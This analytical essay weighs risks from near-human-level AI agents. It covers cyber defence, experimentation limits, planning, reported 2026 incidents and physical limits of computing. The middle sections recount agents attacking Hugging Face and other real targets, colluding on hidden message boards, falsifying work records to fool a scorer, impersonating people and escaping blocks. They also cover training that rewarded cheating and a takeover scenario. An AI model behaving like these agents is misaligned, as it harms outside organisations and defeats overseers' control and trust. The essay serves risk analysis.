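Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defence to limit harm of that sort. Their favourite precedent is the fuzzer, a program that looks for flaws in other software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been far better than people at this for years, and anyone, including an attacker, can download one. Defenders gained more from them because they had fuller access to the systems and could repair the flaws they found. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders in the same way.

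They don't claim the change will be painless. In their later essay, they note that computer worms did billions of dollars of damage before defences caught up, and they list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places that are badly defended now. They recommend resilience, which means preparing systems to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For instance, governments would pay experts to test hospitals and grids, and would reward people who report flaws.

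The July break-in tested the idea that attackers and defenders have the same tools. The attacking agents operated without restrictions on their cybersecurity abilities. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's defenders used Chinese models because they could not use the leading ones from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose cybersecurity abilities the American government had made the companies limit as a condition of release. A discussion in Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar account.

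So the attacker had better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that they had warned that restricting models would deprive defenders of tools while determined attackers found other means. The episode supports their policy but weakens their forecast. Defence can keep up with attack when defenders have good tools and money for repairs, but a small hospital may have neither.

### Experiments take time, materials and hands

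AI's knowledge is also limited. It can read everything that people have written down, but some knowledge comes only from experiments, such as testing drugs on patients or trying out policies in a real economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to refuse to let AI developers rapidly multiply such experiments, and they think societies would be right to do so.

Even in well-understood parts of physics, computing limits how far reasoning alone can get. The band gap of a material is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. Physicists know the equation that governs it, but no computer can solve it exactly for an ordinary crystal, so they use approximations. One fast method is often wrong by a factor of two or more. A much better method, GW, takes 10,000 times as long when the number of electrons rises tenfold.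 If a supercomputer takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it takes about two years for 1,000. When physicists checked the most thorough version of GW against measurements in 2006, it was still off by 11 per cent for zinc oxide and 8 per cent for diamond.

Those calculations are for perfect crystals. An actual lump of silicon has impurities, a temperature and a pressure, and computing can't determine these without measurements. Researchers use calculation to cut thousands of candidate materials down to a few, which they then make and test. A better AI system might choose the candidates very well, but it would still need someone to make and test them.

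The need for trial and error is a serious difficulty for the more exotic stories of AI takeover. In a scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched in 2022, an AI system orders proteins by email and persuades someone to mix them. The mixture becomes a microscopic factory, whose products eventually kill everyone at the same moment. Each stage has to work almost the first time, based on predictions about things that nobody has built. Otherwise the system needs a laboratory, staff and a cover story, and the plan takes months or years instead of days. Each failed trial also gives people a chance to notice, so a plan that depends on secrecy can't survive many failures.

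Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no AI system could compute a realistic utility function (a formula that scores how good each outcome is). In an open world, he reasons, so many things affect one another that no physically possible computer could evaluate every outcome, a difficulty he connects with the "frame problem" in AI. He concludes that the argument from instrumental goals fails. He thinks language models cope with this difficulty because they learn from human writing what is relevant, and that they absorb human values along with it. He adds that they lack the urge to survive that evolution gave to living things, since their goals come from their users.

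An agent needs only a rough guess that more access would help with its task. Heylighen makes a good case against perfect optimisers, but people can't compute a utility function either, and they still know that money is useful. An agent can make such a guess without any urge to survive, and human writing contains many examples of ambition and theft that it could learn from. Heylighen himself accepts that AI agents exploit loopholes in badly designed rewards.

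The strongest objection to the argument from experiments is that some fields need very few experiments, or only quick, low-risk ones. In software, a trial may take seconds, and an agent can run it without help. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned in a few hours by playing against itself, with driverless cars, which took more than two decades because a failed trial on a road can kill someone.

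Harm may not require new knowledge. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that AI cannot greatly improve itself, and that it persuades people no better than the best con artist. The essay still argues that speed, memory and better planning would make AI dangerous enough, using weapons that today's engineers would recognise. However, its hypothetical system does any human mental task 100 times faster than a person, plans better than people do, and has the explicit goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. That is well beyond a near-human-level system with a badly worded instruction. The essay also concedes that the same system could do nothing of interest in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon.

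The need for experiments is therefore a strong reason to expect harm to be easier and faster through computers than in the physical world, but it gives little reason to expect no harm.

### Long plans and short tasks

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), divide work by how soon anyone can judge it. Other people can assess an engineer's bridge design on its merits, but nobody can be confident that a company head's strategy was a good one until years later. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at many tasks of the first kind, including hacking, but to have a much smaller advantage at the second.

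Their reason is that the future becomes unpredictable beyond a certain point, no matter how carefully one thinks about it. A chess program can benefit from planning many moves ahead because the rules never change and the whole board is visible. In business or politics, a plan that depends on a long chain of moves and countermoves is likely to fail at some step, and a clever strategist may do no better than someone following a few sensible rules.

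Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs the other entirely. They see little evidence that the second firm would win. Its chief executive might have a brilliant ten-year plan, but if nobody could explain why the plan was good, the board would have to follow it on trust. They think the contest between humanity and a rogue AI system would be similar. People would have the help of many AI systems built for short tasks. These systems would supply most of AI's usefulness and have no long-term goals of their own.

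As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, the chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, and mayors 6.2, yet those executives earned three times as much as the doctors. This evidence is suggestive at best, because medical schools choose students largely by examination, while voters don't choose mayors by their test scores. Chief executives' average scores also rose with company size, from 5.8 at the smallest companies to 6.7 at the largest, so ability may matter.

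The Swedish figures also give reason for concern, because if a man whose score is only moderately above average can run a city, then a near-human-level system isn't too stupid to hold power. Joseph Stalin and Kim Jong-un, as Barak and Edelman point out, have both controlled nuclear weapons, and neither needed superhuman foresight to do so.

One part of the argument has weakened since 2022, when Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That is no longer true of programming and mathematics, and the line between short and long work will become harder to draw as agents take on longer tasks. But computers can check answers in both fields, so success there is what Barak and Edelman would have predicted.

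A limit on long-range planning, like a lack of lasting goals, makes a takeover much harder but does little to prevent a break-in.

### Accidents short of catastrophe

Many people who accept some of these arguments expect near-human-level agents to cause accidents, mostly in computer systems. They expect contained incidents and some costly disruptions, but not mass deaths or takeover.

Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* (2026) treats the break-in at Hugging Face as a warning about how companies supervise autonomous systems, and criticizes inflated claims about such events. Recorded Future sells security services, so it has an interest in what its readers worry about. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relays Martin Alderson's argument that Hugging Face is unusually exposed because its business involves running models and code from strangers,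 so success there is a poor guide to what agents could do to a better-protected target. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or on the availability of its products, but that report leaves out the effects on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked.

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence support the middle view, expecting that systems just below that level will be manageable. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. This is a higher standard than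 near-human-level AI. The *AI 2027* group adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

But their agreement is conditional. Both groups say that AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. If companies and governments ignore that advice, the accidents could be much larger. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one firm's agent might control almost every consumer device and destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. Even if the harm is mostly digital, it would be more serious on computers that run a hospital than on computers that store photographs.

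The middle view may also soon stop applying. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* team, predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop that makes every claim about what it can't do irrelevant. If so, near-human-level systems won't stay at that level for long, whether or not they are very dangerous themselves, and anyone reassured by their limits should ask how quickly they might help build systems without those limits.

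### What would count against each view

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help settle the matter. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the question. But many of the easier measurements of AI would not show which camp is right. In the joint essay, both camps thought that AI systems might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would have been much surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

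Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuading people to donate to charity would be a poor test of the persuasion prediction, because people often donate willingly. Barak and Edelman's argument would be hard to defend if companies run entirely by AI regularly beat companies with human leaders and AI advisers.

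*AI 2027* forecasts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. If progress continued at its old pace after that point, it would count heavily against the forecast. So would a long delay in reaching strong AGI, since its contributors' median dates, as of late 2025, were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The middle view would be wrong if near-human-level agents killed thousands of people, or gained power that people tried together to take back and couldn't. It is harder to say what should reassure someone who thinks such systems could do this. A few years without serious incidents would not be enough if Carlsmith is right that more capable systems misbehave less when they expect to be caught. Better evidence would be that agents had wide access and badly stated goals for months at a time, and people still contained their out-of-scope actions, including those the agents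 had no reason to think anyone would notice.

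## Whether autonomous agents with poorly specified goals do harm in practice

During 2026, AI agents attacked several real organisations without anyone telling them to. The best-documented attacks happened while companies or governments were testing the agents. These attacks are better evidence of what capable agents do when their goals are faulty than video games or thought experiments are.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

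On 7 July, OpenAI restarted tests on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with tens of thousands of agents working in parallel. ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each, the agent is given a flaw in a piece of software and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ajeya Cotra explained that in many tasks the flaw isn't serious enough for anyone to reach the flag that way. ExploitGym's makers didn't intend this, and they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Either the makers' estimate is too high or models got some correct answers by routes that the rules forbid.

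Each agent had instructions to use only the named flaw and a warning that it would fail if it used another. An agent with an impossible task was therefore certain to fail if it obeyed.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to post a message where others could read it, and asked for ideas. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents were using this message board within hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

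The agents were trying to pass the test, and they soon found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the software. But they had concluded from the research paper about ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected.

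The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. The agents thought the site might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show them how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model attributed several motives to most of them. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records, and 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or login details more generally. The researchers had no time to check these classifications closely. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face had a similar impression, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

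The agents still did a good deal of damage. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took login details for many of its internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one server to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's own code, but the change never went into use. They used an account at another company and a customer's system at a third. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the test shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

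OpenAI's agents had far more autonomy than it had meant to give them, and it was slow to understand what they were doing. Some had begun leaving notes for one another during training in May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing an internal system, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded that system and put it out of action. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing within days. It connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

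### What the agents knew

Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in.

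A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another refused on ethical grounds to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen login details. A third asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request some data. One of them vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the agent obeyed. The agents gave some weight to the rules and to other people, but this seldom changed what they did. The researchers found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

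At least a fifth of the agents studied also showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own work, and about 7 per cent succeeded in altering small parts of them, apparently as tests. The aim was almost always to fool the automatic scorer, and the researchers found only weak and rare signs of attempts to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring, but a record falsified to fool the scorer would also mislead a person who relied on it.

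Wijk and colleagues report that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise some 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and it made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The order of events and the extent of the collaboration are well supported, but the counts of motives are much less certain.

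### Real targets in other security tests

A similar incident occurred two weeks later at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

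Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are hard to interpret because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the messages and followed the instructions.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but thought that in several cases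 only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had made mistakes too. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some others where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it hadn't thought that models trained to behave well would need that instruction.

It is unclear whether the agents understood that their targets were real. Techopedia, citing AISI's technical account, reports that the Anthropic agent reasoned at some points that GitHub, the site where it found the project, was real and that its actions could have consequences. AISI is still unsure whether the agent believed the people were simulated.

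Confusion of this kind may explain another set of break-ins. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests. Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, describes a faulty test in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. An unnamed customer first disclosed the test, also on 30 July. Irregular had built a simulated company and asked models to help a dishonest employee steal data from it, but the name it invented for the company turned out to match a real internet address.

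Most runs stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, models attacked the real address instead, taking login details and getting into a live database. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It believes the models mistook the real site for part of the exercise, and that the case is weak evidence about any particular model because the site was easy to break into. Irregular isn't neutral, since it built the faulty test and works for the developers. If it is right, though, the models weren't knowingly overstepping. They had permission to attack a fictional company and attacked a real one because they couldn't tell the two apart.

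There are probably more cases than the known ones. In September, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude had broken into outside systems during testing in January. According to ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, which draws on a Reuters report, the company discovered this only in August, after an earlier review had missed it.

### An order never to give up

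ExploitGym included impossible tasks by accident, but in October the safety research company Trajectory Labs set one on purpose, to see whether agents would break rules to complete it. It asked them for the official answers to ten problems supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the problems did not exist. The company repeatedly instructed the agents never to stop or give up, but didn't tell them to hack anything or impersonate anyone.

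According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website on 20 October, looking for administrators' login details and private records of how models had performed on the benchmark. Punto Informatico puts the number of agents in the test at 80. Epoch AI noticed the traffic and opened a "hotline" for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages, some in the names of real Epoch AI employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy page Epoch AI had set up. Investigators later found more than 200 attempts to open the private records.

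Trajectory Labs had not asked Epoch AI's permission. It discovered the attack by reading the agents' transcripts, told Epoch AI the next morning, and moved the experiment to a copy of the website. On 23 October some agents realised they were using a copy and found their way back to the real site. Trajectory Labs blocked them, but an agent got around the block. From 26 October the agents had internet access again, this time with Epoch AI's agreement, and made over 65,000 further requests to the decoy page. Even in a sealed environment, agents tried to switch off what looked like the control keeping them offline, and succeeded in all three completed runs. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November.

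Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently verified this. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs acknowledged it had neither gotten permission nor added enough protections of its own.

The damage seems to have been slight. The one successful theft of login details that TecnoAndroid describes was from a copy of the site that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. Still, the experiment adds evidence that the security tests couldn't, because the agents were assigned to find answers to mathematics problems and the model's built-in safeguards were on. Few employers, though, would give such a reckless order. The agents had both an impossible task and an instruction never to stop, so their behaviour doesn't show which mattered more.

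### Faulty tests, training or goals of their own

Some critics blame the people who ran the tests. Scientific American quotes Mitchell as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents, and worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm.

There is good evidence that faulty tests contributed. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Those tasks made up only 22 per cent of the benchmark, so each was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved. The overstepping calculation predicts this, because an agent that can't succeed by permitted means has little to lose. The calculation treats the chance of detection as fixed, but the agents expected a penalty for cheating,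 and many responded by trying to make detection less likely.

But an impossible task doesn't fully explain the behaviour. If OpenAI spread its tens of thousands of agents evenly over the tasks, several thousand must have had an unsolved task, yet only about 1,200 used the board. In AISI's tests, some agents overstepped even when their task was possible. Mitchell's remark also doesn't fit agents that nobody had asked to hack.

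OpenAI's agents had also misbehaved on an ordinary research task. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers who found the posts think the agents were doing a timed online research exercise and were supposed to read the internet but not post on it. The agents asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers then found similar sites. The researchers could see the posts but not the agents' reasoning, so their account of the motives is a guess. The agents behaved much as they did in the Hugging Face attack, though the harm was trivial by comparison.

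Training better explains what these cases have in common. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI later reviewed this training and found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library by testing it from outside, but was rewarded after it gained access to the hidden original and copied it. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a website that gave it no way to set one. It was rewarded after it took control of the underlying system and changed the time.

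Each reward made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that over one of the training runs behind the internal model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply. In the ExploitGym tests, agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the message board. Persistence is useful when an honest solution exists, but when none does, it gives an agent more time to find a dishonest one.

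Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, thinks the problem goes beyond one company's training. He points out in the Scientific American article that several developers' models have behaved this way although "the labs have multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it. If Trajectory Labs named its model correctly, the cases involve OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which makes his point a strong one. The problem may still be solvable, since the companies use broadly similar methods and may have made similar mistakes.

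The most worrying explanation is that the agents had goals beyond those of the test. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often spoke of helping their "peers" or "the collective", and shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. Some risked their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. One agent still had much of its working time left when others urged it to end its run early for the sake of an experiment, and it agreed after some hesitation.

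This counts against the argument that copies with different assignments would be unlikely to cooperate. The agents had different tasks, but their belief that they all faced the same scorer was enough to make hundreds of them cooperate for days. OpenAI thinks they learned to collaborate because it had rewarded them in training for working together through an approved tool. If so, they cooperated out of a habit learned in training and needn't have shared any ambition.

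In other respects the agents behaved unlike systems seeking power for its own sake. Several accepted the end of their own runs once they thought they could no longer pass, although theorists list self-preservation among the instrumental goals. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating lost interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection with the test. Many agents did seek more access and login details than they immediately needed, which fits the theory better, but they mostly hoped these would help them or others pass.

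On this evidence, the most likely cause is faulty tests combined with training that had taught the agents to get a passing score by whatever means worked. The agents really had the goal of passing, though it wasn't the goal OpenAI wanted. That goal could lead them to attack a stranger's computers even if they had no wish for power.

Which explanation is right affects what would prevent another incident. Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards could stop most incidents like its own, at least for now. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that other researchers think better security alone won't prevent attacks like the one on Hugging Face as agents become more capable. Checking whether an invented company name belonged to a real company would have protected that company, but it wouldn't have stopped agents that knew Hugging Face was out of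 scope and attacked it anyway.

### What tests with safeguards off leave open

Most of these agents worked in conditions that customers don't have. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. When it repeated the tests with the software and standing instructions from its products, attacks on outside systems sometimes fell more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI examined.

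These results are preliminary, and they favor the products of the company that reported them. They also don't apply to models that a developer is still training or testing, and one such model did most of the damage to Hugging Face. But they are a good reason not to assume that attacks are as frequent in an office or a hospital as in these tests. AISI likewise found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

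The cases also can't show how much harm the agents would have been willing to do, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. The agent that left Hugging Face's machines running and the one that vetoed the email suggest that some limits remained, but two examples among hundreds of agents are weak evidence. The agents stole data, took over servers and deceived or pestered people. They did not put a hospital or an electrical grid out of action in any of these incidents, or permanently take power from anyone.

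### Failures without a direction

Agents also fail in ways that serve no goal. AI Digest reports that a group of older models, including OpenAI's o3, tried to run a psychology experiment over the internet. They needed 126 responses and collected 39. They then discovered that they had never assigned the participants to the 18 conditions the experiment was meant to compare, so the results were useless.

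A misdirected agent tends to make the same mistake each time it repeats a task, as the boat that circled for points did, while a muddled agent makes a different one each time. This difference matters a great deal when there are many copies. Suppose a million copies each make an error of one unit. If all the errors are in the same direction, they add up to a million units. If each error is equally likely to go either way and the copies err independently, the total is typically about the square root of a million, or 1,000 units. Muddled agents may ruin a lot of work, but on average their mistakes don't favor any particular outcome.

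Confused agents can still do damage. For *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study, twenty researchers spent two weeks working with agents that could run programs and communicate with other people. Some of the interactions were deliberately hostile. The study describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed sensitive information and took destructive actions on the systems they were using. In several cases they reported finishing a task when they hadn't, and an owner who believes such a report may give the agent more responsibility than it can handle. Because the researchers chose these cases as illustrations, the study doesn't show how often such failures happen.

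The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also disorganized. They overwrote one another's work and sometimes impersonated one another by accident. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another volunteered for an experiment that ended its run, and the others learned mainly not to repeat the experiment.

The agents broke in anyway, because only one of them had to find a way in that the others could copy. If 700 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of finding a way in, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because copies of the same model often make the same mistakes. But a large group can still succeed when most of its agents fail, if each attempt takes few resources and the successful agent can share its method with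 the others.

Large numbers of agents help much less when a plan requires many steps to succeed in a row. If a plan has 20 steps and each works nine times in ten, the plan succeeds only about 12 per cent of the time, unless the agents can notice and repair failed steps. Agents are good at this when they get immediate feedback from a computer on whether a step has worked, but much worse when nothing corrects a mistaken belief. For example, the 1,200 agents on the message board shared tens of thousands of messages, and days later many were still trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never run.

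## What the laws of physics allow

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on chips that OpenAI already had. Later systems might think much faster or use much less electricity, and some forecasts of takeover assume enormous gains in both speed and energy efficiency. Physics limits both, so it matters how far today's machines are from those limits.

### Two remote limits

Genewein and colleagues name four physical limits that apply to any intelligent system: Bremermann's limit, the Bekenstein bound, the Landauer limit and the speed of light. The first two are so far from being reached that they hardly matter in practice.

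Bremermann's limit is the maximum speed at which a given mass can compute. In quantum mechanics, the more energy an object has, the faster it can change from one distinct state to another. Since mass is a form of energy, a kilogram of matter can process at most c²/h bits a second, or about 1.4 × 10^50, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. According to NVIDIA, its newest data-centre chip, Rubin, performs 1.75 × 10^16 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Even if each operation processed ten bits and the chip weighed a kilogram, it would be about 33 orders of magnitude below the limit. To get close, a machine would have to use its entire mass as energy for computing, which nothing recognisable as a chip could do.

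The Bekenstein bound limits how much information can be stored in a given space. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h divided by 2π. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere of radius 10 centimetres, the bound is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. A Rubin chip's memory holds about 2.3 × 10^12 bits.

The Landauer limit and the speed of light are much closer to what engineers already deal with.

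### The energy cost of an operation

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information must give off heat. A memory cell that stores one bit can be in either of two states. Resetting it to zero leaves it in one state whatever it held before. This makes the cell more orderly, so disorder has to increase somewhere else to compensate. Erasing one bit therefore produces at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

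Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use Landauer's limit to estimate how much arithmetic a joule of energy could support. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one leaves eight bits to erase. Intermediate steps leave a few more, so they assume ten erasures per FLOP. Rounding Landauer's figure to 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They put the chips of early 2025 near 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement (about 6.5 orders of magnitude).

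The gap is almost the same for newer hardware. A rack of 72 Rubin chips performs 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic and draws at most 227 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's power management documentation. That is 5.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, 6.7 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. In 4-bit arithmetic the rack performs twice as many operations, but each erases about half as many bits, so the ceiling also doubles and the gap stays the same. These are peak rates. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) allows for cooling, networks and chips waiting for data, and uses 10^12 FLOP per joule for real work, which makes the gap about 7.5 orders of magnitude.

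Real chips are unlikely ever to close the whole gap with the Landauer minimum. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) notes that this minimum applies to an idealised machine that works slowly, and that real logic gates typically give off about 100,000 times as much heat. Cooling the chips doesn't help. Erasing a bit takes less energy at a low temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat out into a warm room. The one known way around the limit is reversible computing. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it doesn't have to erase anything, but today's chips don't work this way.

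Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a tighter limit for the kind of silicon chip in nearly every computer. They assumed that a transistor must use 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum energy per switch to be reliable, and that one 4-bit operation switches 30 to 3,000 transistors. The chip also has to charge the wires between transistors, which can take more energy than the switching. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule in 4-bit arithmetic, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip at the time. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction.

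Ho and colleagues also report that the efficiency of graphics chips had been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 20 years, and reaching the Landauer ceiling would take about 60. AI might help engineers improve chips faster, but the industry's own roadmap gave a much more pessimistic forecast of how far transistors would shrink by 2037.

### The brain as a benchmark

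The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to answer that question. One was to estimate the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks. Another was to start with the computing power AI uses to roughly do the job of one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith considered 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, and thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough.

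Carlsmith also used the Landauer limit to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. A brain that spent all of its 20 watts on erasing bits could erase about 7 × 10^21 a second. At ten erasures per FLOP, that would be 7 × 10^20 FLOP per second. He didn't think the method was conclusive, but he gave less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second.

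Dividing his range by 20 watts puts the brain on the same scale as the chips:

| System | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, if it matches 10^13 FLOP per second | 5 × 10^11 |
| Rubin rack, 16-bit arithmetic | 1.3 × 10^12 |
| Rubin rack, 8-bit arithmetic | 5.6 × 10^12 |
| Brain, if it matches 10^15 FLOP per second | 5 × 10^13 |
| Limit for today's kind of chip, 4-bit arithmetic (Ho and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10^15 |
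| Brain, if it matches 10^17 FLOP per second | 5 × 10^15 |
| Landauer ceiling, 8-bit arithmetic (Davidson and colleagues) | 3 × 10^19 |

By Carlsmith's middle estimate of how much computation the brain does, the brain is about nine times as efficient as a Rubin rack doing 8-bit arithmetic. His range runs from a low estimate that makes the rack about ten times as efficient as the brain to a high one that makes the brain 900 times as efficient as the rack. Sharma estimates that the brain is 30 to 3,000 times as efficient, but he starts from a higher range for the brain and a lower figure for the chips. Brains may be vastly more efficient than computers, as is commonly claimed, but that depends on how much computation the brain does, which nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand.

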